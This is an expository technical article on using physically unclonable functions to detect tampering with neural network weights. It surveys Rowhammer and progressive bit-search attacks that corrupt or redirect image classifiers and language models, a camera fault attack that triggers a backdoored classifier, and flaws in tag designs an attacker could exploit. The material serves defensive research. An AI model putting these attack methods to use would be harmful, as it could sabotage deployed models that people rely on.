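# Physically unclonable functions as integrity checks for neural network weights

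## What a PUF is, what an integrity tag is, and what a flipped weight does

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit, or sometimes another kind of physical object, that turns an input into an output in a way that depends on small, accidental variations in manufacturing. Two chips with the same layout, cut from the same wafer, give different outputs for the same input, and no factory controls its process finely enough to build a third chip that matches either one. Manufacturers use PUFs mostly to identify chips and to supply them with secret keys; NXP has put them in smart cards since 2010. There is a smaller body of research on whether PUFs can also protect neural networks. A trained network consists largely of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. These are stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker without permission to write to them may still be able to flip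 single bits. Researchers hope that a PUF on the same chip could reveal the change.

### Challenges, responses and two kinds of PUF

A PUF's input is called a challenge, and its output is called a response. A recorded challenge and its response form a challenge-response pair. The name "PUF" dates from 2002, when researchers also described the first PUF on a silicon chip.

One common type of PUF needs no special circuit. Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, holds each bit in a pair of inverters that drive each other's inputs, so the pair rests in one of two stable states, 0 or 1. The transistors in each pair differ slightly in threshold voltage, the voltage at which they begin to conduct, so most cells tend to start in the same state each time the chip powers up. Reading a block of SRAM straight after power-up, before any program has written to it, gives a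 pattern of zeros and ones specific to that chip. The challenge is the address of the block, and the response is the start-up pattern. The pattern is slightly noisy because a few cells are so nearly balanced that their starting state varies randomly. Groups at Philips and the University of Massachusetts introduced the SRAM PUF at the same time, in 2007.

An arbiter PUF measures delays instead. A signal enters two side-by-side paths at once and travels along both through a chain of switches. Each switch takes one bit of the challenge and swaps the two signals' paths if the bit is 1, or lets them go straight on if it is 0. A latch at the end, called the arbiter, outputs 1 if the upper signal arrives first and 0 if the lower one does. The paths are designed to be equally long, so random variation in the wires and gates determines which signal arrives first.

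The arithmetic is short. Let Δᵢ be the lead of the upper signal after switch i. A straight switch adds its own small imbalance aᵢ to the lead, and a crossing switch first reverses the lead and then adds another imbalance bᵢ:

- challenge bit 0: Δᵢ = Δᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ
- challenge bit 1: Δᵢ = −Δᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

Suppose a toy chip has two switches, with a₁ = 3, b₁ = −2, a₂ = −1 and b₂ = 4 picoseconds. Challenge 00 gives a lead of 3 after the first switch and 2 after the second, so the response is 1. Challenge 10 gives −2 and then −3, so the response is 0. Challenges 01 and 11 end with leads of 1 and 6, so the response to both is 1. Another chip of the same design has different values of a and b, and so a different table of responses.

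Two switches allow four challenges, but 64 switches allow 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far more than anyone could record. A PUF with this many challenges is called a strong PUF. The SRAM type is a weak PUF, used mainly to derive keys. Its challenges grow only in proportion to the number of cells, so an attacker with access could read them all. "Strong" and "weak" describe the number of challenges, not the level of security, which is one reason the standard ISO/IEC 20897 uses "extensive" and "confined" instead. Strong PUFs are more exposed to modeling attacks, in which someone who has recorded enough challenge-response pairs learns to predict the rest. This is possible in the toy model above because it needs only two numbers per switch, so 128 numbers determine every response of a 64-switch chip.

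Engineers judge a PUF by two figures, and both rest on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two equally long bit strings differ. The strings 10110010 and 10011010 differ in two places out of eight, a fractional distance of 0.25. Uniqueness compares chips with each other. The tester gives k chips the same challenge, takes the distance HD between the n-bit responses R of every pair of chips, and averages:

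uniqueness = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ HD(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) / n, over all pairs i < j

The ideal value is 0.5. At a distance of 1, every bit of the two chips' responses would differ, so anyone who knew one response would know the other.

Reliability compares a chip with itself. The tester repeats one challenge m times, usually at several temperatures and supply voltages, and sets each new response R′ against a reference response R:

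reliability = 1 − (1/m) × Σ HD(R, R′ₜ) / n, over the repetitions t = 1 to m

Here the ideal is 1, and most designs fall short of it. A chip that derives a key from such responses needs error correction, usually through a procedure called a fuzzy extractor. An integrity check must also distinguish responses changed by altered data from those changed only by a warm chip.

### Checksums, hashes and message authentication codes

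An integrity tag is a short value that a device computes from data, stores, and computes again later to see whether the data has changed. There are several ways to compute one, and they differ most clearly if the attacker can rewrite both the data and the stored tag.

A checksum is the integrity tag that takes the least computation. In a simple version, the device adds up all the bytes in a block, divides by 256 and stores the remainder. Any single flipped bit changes the remainder, but two flips can cancel out. Flipping the top bit of a byte changes the sum by 128, so flipping the top bits of two bytes changes it by either 0 or 256, and the remainder stays the same. An attacker can therefore flip the top bits of any two bytes without having to change the tag. An attacker who can also rewrite the tag can make any change at all, because recomputing the sum requires no secret. More elaborate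 checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy checks in network hardware, catch more kinds of accidental error, but anyone who knows the formula can still work out changes that cancel.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, prevents the canceling. It reduces data of any length to a fixed number of bits, 256 in this case, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. An attacker who can alter the weights but not the stored hash therefore has no known practical way to pass the check. But the function is public and uses no secret, so an attacker who can alter both can change the weights, hash the result and overwrite the old value. The protection therefore depends on keeping the reference hash somewhere the attacker cannot write.

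A message authentication code (MAC) is an integrity tag computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker who alters the weights cannot compute a matching tag without the key, and guessing a 128-bit tag succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ tries on average. The attacker can still replay an old block of data with its old tag, which will pass unless the device also checks a version number that the attacker cannot reset. If the key is stored in the same memory as the weights and the attacker can read that memory, the MAC offers no more protection than a plain hash. A PUF helps because the chip can regenerate the key at each start and need not keep it in memory when the power is off.

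### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many deployed networks store their weights as small integers, a form of compression called quantization. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, uses an 8-bit integer format for all network weights, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. In the scheme that they describe, each layer has a step size, equal to its largest absolute parameter divided by 127, and each weight is a whole number of steps. The memory holds that whole number in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively:

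integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a weight of 85, which is 01010101 in binary. Flipping its lowest bit gives 01010100, or 84. Flipping its top bit, the sign bit, gives 11010101, or −43. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.635, each integer step is worth 0.005. The network should then multiply by 0.425, but it multiplies by 0.420 after the first flip and by −0.215 after the second. The lowest bit changes the weight by one step and the sign bit changes it by 128, about half of the range that the format can express.

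A flipped bit can change a floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit integer weight, so earlier researchers regarded quantization as some protection against random flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) give the example of 0.5 in 16-bit floating point, which becomes 32,768 when the top bit of its exponent flips.

The attacker still needs a way to flip a bit without permission to write to it. Lasers and voltage changes can do it, but most attacks on neural networks use Rowhammer, which needs only software. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program accesses one row repeatedly, charge leaks faster from the neighboring rows, and some of their cells flip once the number of accesses between two refreshes passes a threshold. The weak cells differ from one memory device to another. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks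 without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of DRAM, that found between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. An attacker has to map the weak cells and then get the operating system to place the victim's weights in them.

Graphics processors, which run most large models, have the same weakness. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of NVIDIA GPUs and degraded model accuracy by up to 80%. According to *GPUThor* (2026), error-correcting memory was enough to stop that attack and the other GPU attacks that soon followed. *GPUThor* presents stronger access patterns aimed at GPUs with error correction turned on.

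### How an attacker finds the bits that matter

Random flips seldom do much harm to a quantized network. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then introduced progressive bit search, a method for choosing which bits to flip, and later attacks have built on it.

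The attacker works on a copy of the model with a small batch of inputs, 256 images in the main experiments, and tries to raise the loss, which here measures how far the outputs differ from those of the intact model. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for every weight, from which the attacker can calculate the gradient for every bit. Bit i moves its weight by 2ⁱ steps, so its gradient is the weight's gradient times 2ⁱ times the step size, with a minus sign for the sign bit. High bits in sensitive weights therefore have the gradients with the largest magnitude. Flipping a 0 to a 1 raises the loss only if the bit's gradient is positive, and flipping a 1 to a 0 raises it only if the gradient is negative.

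The gradient only estimates how a flip will change the loss, and the estimate can be unreliable for a change as large as 128 steps, so the search tests its candidates. In each layer it picks the bit with the largest absolute gradient, flips it, runs the batch, records the loss and flips the bit back. After it has done this for every layer, it permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most and begins the next round on the damaged model. A round takes one gradient computation and one trial per layer, whereas an exhaustive search would need a trial for each of ResNet-18's 93.5 million weight bits.

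Thirteen flips were enough to reduce that network to guessing among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Eleven were enough for the larger ResNet-50. The location of the flips also mattered, at least in VGG16, an older classifier that Rakin and colleagues tested on ten categories. Twenty flips in its first layer cut accuracy to 10%, which is chance, while twenty in its last layer left it at 85%. They attribute this to early errors growing as they pass through later layers, although they found the flips more evenly spread in ResNets.

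*DeepHammer* (2020) brought the search closer to real hardware by skipping every candidate bit for which the victim's memory has no weak cell at the right offset that flips in the right direction. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) aimed to cause a chosen misclassification rather than a general loss of accuracy. With 27 flips in ResNet-18, it made the network classify every picture of a hen as a goose, while accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at 59%. An owner watching for a collapse in accuracy could easily miss such an attack, which is much of the reason for checking the weights themselves.

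### Large language models

Guo and colleagues found that flipping a single bit can ruin a model with billions of weights. Their search multiplies each weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip can make to the weight while keeping it between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. A defense that checks only for out-of-range values would therefore miss the flip. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

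| Model (8-bit weights) | Test | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 13 | 69.5% | below 0.2% | Rakin and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 11 | 75.8% | below 0.2% | Rakin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 1 | 69% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 1 | 79% | 8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 24 (median of successful simulated runs) | 60.4% | 25% or less | Abumandour and colleagues |
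| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | about 66 (mean, real Rowhammer) | 62.2% | 25% (median) | Abumandour and colleagues |

The single-flip results are best cases for the attacker. Guo and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the weights, report the best of three runs and score each run on 100 questions. When they confined the search to the 8-bit weights, leaving out the few parameters that stay in floating point, it succeeded in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. A model that scores 0% where guessing would give 25% has probably stopped producing answers in the expected form, which any user would notice. Subtler damage takes more flips. *SilentStriker* (2025) needed around 50 to degrade a language model severely while keeping its output fluent.

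Models also differ a good deal. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the 64 highest-ranked bits from progressive bit search and flipped them one at a time, restoring the model after each. In Mistral-7B, 44 of the 64 flips removed at least half of the accuracy on MMLU questions. In Gemma-2-2B only 3 did, and in Llama-2-7B none did. The Llama-2-7B result is partly due to its starting accuracy of 47.1%, which is so low that even a drop to pure guessing would be a loss of slightly less than half. Still, 60 of the 64 flips removed less than a tenth of its accuracy, so it seems hard to break with these bits. A different search method found more damaging bits for Llama-2-7B, with 63 of 64 flips removing between a tenth and a half of its accuracy.

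These searches all read the weights, but CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowing only the model's architecture. It flips bits in the few small groups of parameters that quantized models keep at high precision, such as the biases of image classifiers and the normalization weights of language models. The flips can be at almost any bit of these parameters. In the classifiers, a bias is a 32-bit integer that the network adds to every output of a channel, so one high-order flip can push the whole channel to its limit on every input. In simulation, up to 64 flips in the high-precision parameters reduced each of four language models to chance in at least 81.5% of runs, compared with at most 12.5% for flips scattered at random over all parameters. The attack also worked on a desktop computer with current software and the usual Rowhammer mitigation in its memory. An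 integrity tag computed over only the 8-bit weights would cover more than 99.96% of the parameter bits in the four language models but would miss this attack entirely.

Accidental bit flips are a smaller but real worry. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) puts the share of vulnerable bits at under 0.01%, which fits the mild effect of random flips on ResNet-18. But *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random errors at a rate of 3 in 10,000 weight bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, while 26 (5.2%) made it collapse. Replaying the errors one by one in representative cases revealed single bits that could cause the collapse on their own. A check that tolerates an occasional flipped bit because most are harmless would miss some of these.

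### Four approaches

The question is whether a chip's manufacturing variation can help reveal such changes in the weights it runs, down to one bit among billions. In the most direct approach, the device derives a challenge from the weights and stores the PUF's response as the integrity tag. A more conventional design uses the PUF only to produce a secret key and checks the weights with standard cryptography. A third approach alters the weights so that the network computes correctly only on the chip whose PUF responses undo the alteration. The last approach uses no PUF and checks for flipped weights with checksums, hashes or a second model. These methods take fewer resources, so a PUF has to offer something they lack.

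## The PUF response used as the tag

Hely, Flikkema and Cambou's patent *PUF-Based Data Integrity* (2022) gives the fullest description of the most direct of the four approaches. It describes a memory system that turns each piece of data into a challenge and stores the PUF's response as the data's tag. They filed the application in September 2020, and the US patent office granted it in December 2022. Northern Arizona University offers the invention for licensing on a web page titled *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) to Secure Data and Detect Corruption*.

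The inventors had ordinary program data in mind, such as a variable that an attacker overwrites through a software bug or a register that a laser disturbs. They mention AI only in a list of devices that might use the scheme. But the scheme also applies to weights, which suit it better than most data because a device usually writes them once and then only reads them.

### Writing and reading a block

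The system consists of a processor, a memory, a memory interface between the two, and a PUF device. When the processor stores data D, the interface writes it to the memory at address A. The interface then sends the PUF device a copy of D, the address and, optionally, a nonce N, a random number that the system draws at power-on and keeps until the power goes off. The PUF device combines these into a challenge, and its response goes into the memory as the tag T. On a later read, the PUF device repeats the procedure with D′, whatever the memory now holds at that address:

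- writing: T = PUF(f(D, A, N))
- reading: T′ = PUF(f(D′, A, N))

A comparator checks whether T′ equals T. If they differ, it raises an alarm, which can interrupt the program, alert an operator, disable network functions or reset the system.

The challenge includes the address so that an attacker cannot copy a valid block and its tag to another address, for example to swap two layers of a network. The nonce invalidates tags from earlier power cycles, so an attacker can replay a tag only within the current one. Hely and colleagues concede that an attacker who learns a valid challenge-response pair can use it to plant data undetected, but only at that address, on that chip and until the next restart.

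If the interface tags every write, the scheme can't detect a buffer overflow, the inventors' first example of an attack, because the overflow is an ordinary write by the processor and gets a valid tag too. The program therefore has to mark which writes should be tagged. This is easy for weights, since the interface can tag them while the model loads and then stop tagging writes to that region. Rowhammer and lasers flip bits without going through the interface, so they leave the old tag in place.

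A second version keeps the tags out of the processor's reach, which protects them from malicious software. The memory interface can access only the register that holds the data, and the PUF device can access only a second register, the shadow register, that holds the tags. Because registers are small, this version would suit a processor's own critical values, or perhaps a very small network.

Another addition lets the device repair the damage. A remote server stores each tag with the challenge that produced it. After an alarm, the device sends the server the address and the stored tag. The server finds the matching challenge and checks that it contains the same address. If it does, the server returns the challenge, and the device reads the original data from it. If not, the tag may be damaged, and the device recovers nothing. The method works only if the challenge contains the data in plain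 form, because the device cannot recover data from a hash. For weights, the server would in effect store the whole model, and the device could just as easily fetch the damaged block from the publisher's file.

Hely and colleagues also allow several processors to share a PUF, so that one writes and tags the data and another checks it. This would suit a chip where a general processor loads a model and an accelerator runs it.

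### The case against duplicates and parity codes

The inventors object to existing checks mainly because an attacker can predict them. A system that compares two stored copies of its data will miss an attack that makes the same change to both. An attacker who can overwrite a parity code, which is a kind of checksum, can recompute it to match the altered data. Some systems place known values, called canaries, among the data and check them from time to time, but an attacker who knows the values can leave them intact. The inventors think a copy in a separate memory that the processor cannot reach works well, but the extra memory costs money and constrains the design.

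They add that an attack that defeats one of these checks on one machine will work on every machine of the same design. A PUF response differs from chip to chip, so an attacker who obtains valid tags for one device learns nothing about the tags for another.

These are good arguments against a second copy or a parity code, but weaker arguments for a PUF, because a MAC with a different secret key on each chip is just as unpredictable and chip-specific. The inventors' comparison does not include MACs.

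### One block of weights

Suppose a device protects each 64-byte block of its weights with a 128-bit tag. The first weight in one block is 85, the example from the previous section, and an attacker flips its sign bit. The tags below are invented, and only the first 4 of their 16 bytes appear.

| Event | First weight | Response from the PUF | Stored tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 85 (01010101) | 3A 91 C7 0E | 3A 91 C7 0E | tag stored |
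| Read, block intact | 85 (01010101) | 3A 91 C7 0E | 3A 91 C7 0E | match |
| Read after the flip | −43 (11010101) | 5C 27 E2 9B | 3A 91 C7 0E | alarm |

Changing one bit of the block changed 16 of the 32 visible bits of the response. In a well-designed system, about half of all 128 response bits would change.

The chance that the flip goes unnoticed follows from this. If each bit of the new response is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other bits and the old tag are, then each bit matches the stored tag with probability 1/2, and all n bits match with probability

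P = (1/2)ⁿ

For a 128-bit tag, the chance of a match is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Overwriting the stored tag with a guess doesn't improve the attacker's chance, since any fixed guess is equally likely to match the new response. If the flips are spread over k blocks, all k tags of n bits each have to match, and the chance falls to (1/2)ⁿᵏ.

Real PUF responses may be biased. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the attacker's best guess for an n-bit tag is all ones, which passes with probability 0.6ⁿ. For 128 bits that is still only about 1 in 2⁹⁴, but shorter tags have a smaller security margin. Hely and colleagues envisage tags of 16 to 128 bits, and a 16-bit tag with this bias would pass once in about 3,500 guesses, compared with once in 65,536 if the bits were unbiased.

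A designer might accept short tags to save storage. A 128-bit tag for every 64 bytes adds 25% to the memory used by the weights, or about 2 GB for a model with eight billion 8-bit weights. A 16-bit tag adds about 3%. The inventors acknowledge that the overhead may be too large for some applications, and they suggest compressing the tags, keeping only a sample of the response bits, or covering several data items with one tag. Compression is unlikely to help, because a good response looks random and random bits do not compress. Sampling shortens the tag, so the odds above apply. Covering more data with each tag saves space, but the device then has to read all of that data to check any part of it.

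### A small change must change the whole response

All of these odds hold only if the response to altered data is unrelated to the response to the original. Hely and colleagues attribute this lack of relationship to the "PUF avalanche effect". An avalanche effect means that changing one input bit changes each output bit with probability one half. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to have this property, but many PUFs lack it.

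The arbiter PUF from the previous section is a clear example. Engineers usually analyze it by transforming the challenge bits b₁ to bₙ into products, in the form that *A lightweight PUF-based authentication protocol* (2024) uses to train a model of such circuits:

φ(i) = (2bᵢ − 1)(2bᵢ₊₁ − 1) … (2bₙ − 1)

Each factor is +1 or −1. The final lead of the upper signal is a weighted sum of these products plus a constant, with weights that depend on the chip. The response is the sign of that lead. The first challenge bit appears only in φ(1), so flipping it changes one term and usually leaves the response unchanged. The last challenge bit appears in every product, so flipping it reverses the sign of every term except the constant and nearly always changes the response.

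If the timing imbalances in a 64-switch chain are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the leads before and after a flip of bit j have a correlation of (65 − 2j)/64. They have opposite signs with probability arccos(correlation)/π, which gives estimates of 5.6% for the first bit, 49.5% for the 32nd and 94.4% for the last. Only flips near the middle of the chain come close to the 50% that the tag requires.

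Suppose a device gets a 128-bit tag by sending the same challenge through 128 separate chains. A flip in the first position changes about 7 bits of the tag on average, and about once in 1,700 cases it changes none. With 16 chains and a 16-bit tag, the flip would go undetected about 40% of the time. A comparison that tolerates a few wrong bits, to allow for noise, would miss even more flips.

The remedy is to hash the data first and use the hash to form the challenge. One flipped weight bit then changes about half of the challenge bits, so the PUF no longer has to provide the avalanche effect. Hely and colleagues list hashing as one option and the plain string of data, address and nonce as another. The hash has to come before the PUF, because hashing the response can't distinguish an altered block from the original if both produce the same raw response. Some designs do hash the response, which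 *DUFT* (2026) describes as a way to keep an adversary from observing the raw challenge-response pairs.

### Different blocks must not share a challenge

A 64-byte block has 512 bits, but a 64-switch arbiter PUF accepts only 64 bits, so the device has to compress the data. A poorly chosen compression method lets an attacker bypass the PUF.

A device might cut the block into eight 64-bit words, each holding eight weights, and XOR them to form the challenge. Each challenge bit then shows whether the number of ones in its position across the eight words is odd. If an attacker flips the sign bits of the first and ninth weights, which occupy the same position in the first two words, the changes cancel and the challenge stays the same. The PUF returns the original response, so the tag is certain to pass, even though the attacker has learned nothing about the PUF. Such pairs are easy to find. The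 block's 64 sign bits form 2,016 pairs, of which 224, or one in nine, cancel in this way.

A cryptographic hash prevents this as long as the device uses enough of its output. If only 64 bits of a SHA-256 hash reach the PUF, an attacker can try altered blocks on another computer until one gives the same 64 bits, which takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. That is a lot of computation, but far less than guessing a 128-bit tag would take. Someone who supplies the model needs only about 2³², or four billion, attempts, because he can prepare many harmless and many harmful versions of a block and look for one of each with the same challenge. He would then have the device tag the harmless version and later swap in the harmful one. A nonce kept secret until the model has loaded prevents this preparation, but the patent does not require secrecy. Deriving 128 different challenges from the full 256-bit hash, one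 for each bit of the tag, is safer because an altered block then passes by this route only if its full hash is the same.

A Rowhammer attacker can try far fewer changes, because only weak cells flip. Abumandour and colleagues cite a median rate of 33 flippable bits per million. At that rate, a 64-byte block has 0.02 flippable bits on average, so most blocks have no altered version to try. A single tag over eight billion 8-bit weights would cover about two million flippable bits, enough for any search. Covering more data with each tag therefore saves storage but makes it more important that the compression is sound.

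The number of possible tags also depends on the type of PUF. The patent's broadest claim on the memory version and its claim on the corresponding method cover only challenges that indicate an address in an array of PUF elements. *DUFT* points out that the amount of memory in such a PUF limits the number of challenges it accepts. If the hash selects one starting address in an array of 2²⁰ (about a million) cells, and the device reads 128 cells in a row from there, the tag is 128 bits long but has only about a million possible values. A random change therefore passes about once in a million attempts.

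Choosing a separate address for each bit avoids that limit. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) shows working hardware that does this to authenticate a device to a server, using memory cells that differ in electrical resistance. The system hashes random bytes and a password with SHA-256 and splits the result into pairs of cell addresses. Each pair yields one response bit, and the enrollment record lets the server skip pairs whose cells are too similar to give the same bit every time. The system generates about one and a half times as many pairs as it needs to allow for these rejections. An integrity check could hash the weights, address and nonce instead of the password and random bytes, but the chip would then need its own list of unstable cells.

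With either type of PUF, the device runs a full cryptographic hash circuit over every block. HMAC, a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, would need only that circuit and a secret key.

### Tags made on each chip

A publisher can compute a model's SHA-256 hash once and send it to every customer, but PUF response tags differ from chip to chip, and the publisher does not have the chips. Each device therefore has to produce its own tags after the model arrives, much as a manufacturer first records a PUF's responses during enrollment.

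A matching tag therefore proves only that the block has not changed since the device tagged it. If someone altered the model before then, whether on the publisher's server, during the download or in the device's flash storage, the PUF will tag the altered weights just as it would the real ones. Publishers usually guard against this with a digital signature. The publisher hashes the model and signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before it accepts the model.

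If the device loads the model into main memory, checks the signature and then rereads the weights to tag them, an attacker can flip a bit between the two passes and get a valid tag for the altered weights. The device can avoid this by reading each block once, feeding the same copy to the signature check and the PUF, and using the tags only if the signature is valid.

With the optional nonce, the tags expire whenever the power goes off, and the device has to repeat the procedure at every start. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights needs 125 million tags, one for every 64 bytes. The PUF also seems unnecessary if no tag has to last beyond one session, because a random key drawn at power-on and held in an on-chip register would serve as well. A PUF is useful mainly when the tags have to remain valid across restarts, as with weights that stay in flash storage for months. The design then has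 to give up the nonce or store it, and an attacker could replay blocks from earlier sessions.

In earlier work on software attestation, a device computes a checksum of its own memory to convince a remote verifier that it is running the right program. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011) added a PUF to this exchange and designed their scheme to work with any existing attestation protocol. The verifier does not have the chip, so it needs another practical way to check the PUF's responses, and they compare several. A model publisher who wanted to issue PUF tags in advance would face the same problem.

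### A network protocol and a camera

Two later designs also combine PUFs with integrity checks. In *A Novel Integrity Protocol Based on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Al-Meer and Al-Kuwari (2023) propose one for small, low-power networked devices. They define a threat model, the Physically Active Attack, and a security goal, Integrity Preserving, and report a formal proof that the protocol meets the goal under that attack. They also claim resistance to replay, cloning, brute force, physical attacks and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone alters messages between two parties. The claim about man-in-the-middle attacks and the emphasis on low communication overhead suggest that the protocol is mainly for data passing between devices. They name finance, healthcare and energy as uses. The patent has no such proof, but this proof applies to the protocol's own threat model, and extending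 it to Rowhammer flips in stored weights would take a separate argument.

The other design protects the images that a network receives. *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (2024) describes the hardware, which a group at Ritsumeikan University in Japan built. The group had earlier shown that an attacker can add a small mark to the corner of an image by causing electrical faults on the cable between a camera chip and its host. If the attacker has also planted a backdoor in the classifier, the mark can make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

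The camera's pixels are the PUF. Each pixel's amplifying transistor has a slightly different voltage offset, which a normal camera subtracts. In PUF mode, the sensor keeps the offsets and compares vertically adjacent pixels, and each comparison gives one bit. The system hashes 704 of these bits into a key and uses it to compute an HMAC over every frame. About 1.6% of the response bits vary, so an error-correcting code lets the host derive the same key. The calculated failure rate is 7.8 in 10 million.

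The camera uses the PUF response to derive a key, never as the tag itself, so it belongs with the second of the four approaches. It does show that checking a continuous stream of data can add little overhead. The sensor has no room to store a whole frame, so the circuit hashes 57 pixels at a time as they are read out. Each group takes 57 clock cycles to read and 26 to hash, so the hashing keeps up with the readout, and the circuit needs 576 bits of extra memory instead of about 3 million. The camera sends the MAC in a row of unused pixels, where it takes up 0.017% of the image. An accelerator that reads its weights in a fixed order could use the same method.

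The test was small. The group altered two areas of different sizes in captured images, and the check rejected both alterations and accepted an untouched image. The controller made the changes digitally after computing the MAC, so no one injected a fault into the cable. No classifier ran on the images. The new circuits were on a programmable chip beside the sensor.

### Experiments on network weights

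A search found no published experiment that stored PUF responses as integrity tags for neural network weights. Hely and colleagues report no measurements on any data.

Much of the research that combines PUFs with neural networks is about theft. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) reviews 37 works on PUFs that need no special hardware, focusing on binding a model to one device so that nobody can copy it and run it elsewhere. *PDF* (2026) and *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) use a PUF to mark a network so that its owner can trace imitations that other people train on its outputs. A marked network could still run with a flipped sign bit.

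Experiments on flipped weights tend to use other checks. *SANAI* (2026), for example, computes parity bits with a key, hides them in the weights, and tests them against re-implementations of published bit-flip attacks. The key also controls the recovery of damaged weights. The paper presents this mechanism as fault tolerance with light access control, and explicitly not as a cryptographic guarantee.

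A model as small as ResNet-18 would be enough for the missing experiment. Its 93.5 million weight bits fill about 183,000 blocks of 64 bytes, and an attack with 13 flips changes at most 13 of them. With a sound hash and a 128-bit tag, the device should detect every changed block, but the false alarm rate is harder to predict. If a noisy response caused a mismatch in one block in a million, a device that checked every block each time it ran the network would raise a false alarm about once every five or six runs.

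## The PUF used only to produce a secret key

In a more conventional design, the PUF supplies only a secret key when the chip starts, and the chip uses that key to compute an ordinary MAC over each block of weights as the integrity tag.

Much of the argument for this design comes from research on authentication, in which a chip proves its identity to a server. *Secure Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs*, by Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, reviews eight authentication schemes built on strong PUFs and recommends none of them in its current form. The responses of strong PUFs are noisy, biased and correlated, and the circuits needed to compensate cancel most of the hardware savings expected from PUFs. The paper finds it more promising to take a single key from a weak PUF and use a hash function for the rest of the scheme. It judges this simpler design better than the controlled PUF,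 one of the eight schemes, which hashes both the input and the output of a PUF. This is partly because the controlled PUF needs a PUF with an enormous number of challenges in addition to the hashes. A tag computed as a PUF's response to hashed weights would likewise need such a PUF in addition to a hash.

### From a noisy response to a stable key

A MAC key must be identical at every start, because a single wrong bit would make every stored tag fail. PUF responses are much less stable. Sepúlveda, Wilgerodt and Pehl write in *Towards memory integrity and authenticity of multi-processors system-on-chip using physical unclonable functions* (2019) that designers allow for error rates of up to 15% or even 25% per response bit. A fuzzy extractor uses an error-correcting code to recover the same key despite these errors. The simplest such code repeats each bit several times.

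At enrollment, the chip draws a random secret S and repeats each bit five times to form a codeword C. It reads its PUF response X and stores the helper data W = X ⊕ C, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 elsewhere. It then discards S, C and X. When the chip later starts up, it reads the PUF again, gets a slightly different response X′, and computes C′ = W ⊕ X′, which is the original codeword with an error wherever the response has changed. A majority vote in each group of five bits recovers S, and the chip hashes S to obtain the key.

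The following example stores a secret of three bits.

| Value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Codeword C | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Response at enrollment, X | 10110 | 01101 | 00111 |
| Helper data, W = X ⊕ C | 01001 | 01101 | 11000 |
| Response at a later start, X′ | 10010 | 01101 | 10101 |
| Noisy codeword, C′ = W ⊕ X′ | 11011 | 00000 | 01101 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |

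Three of the 15 response bits changed, but the secret is still correct. A third error in the last group would have reversed its vote.

Five copies are far too few for a 128-bit key. If each response bit is wrong with probability 0.15, a majority vote among five fails 2.7% of the time, and the key would come out wrong at about 97% of starts. Sepúlveda and colleagues designed for one failure in a million. A repetition code alone would need 47 copies of each bit to reach that rate, or 6,016 response bits. Designers therefore combine more efficient codes. Sepúlveda and colleagues estimate that a 128-bit key takes 1,000 to 3,000 response bits, which about 0.4 kB of SRAM can supply.

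The helper data can sit in ordinary memory where anyone can read it. If the response bits are unbiased and independent, W fits both possible values of each secret bit equally well, so it reveals nothing about S. Biased response bits leak information about S. W copies the response where the secret bit is 0 and inverts it where the secret bit is 1, so if 60% of a chip's response bits are 1, W tends to contain more ones in the first case and more zeros in the second. With 47 copies of each secret bit, an attacker who counts the ones would guess each bit correctly about 92% of the time.

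The final hash can make up for such leaks only if the secret is long enough, because hashing condenses the unpredictability left in the secret and cannot add any. In this example, the chip would need roughly 1,000 secret bits to produce a full-strength 128-bit key, so a less biased PUF or a code designed for biased responses would be a better choice.

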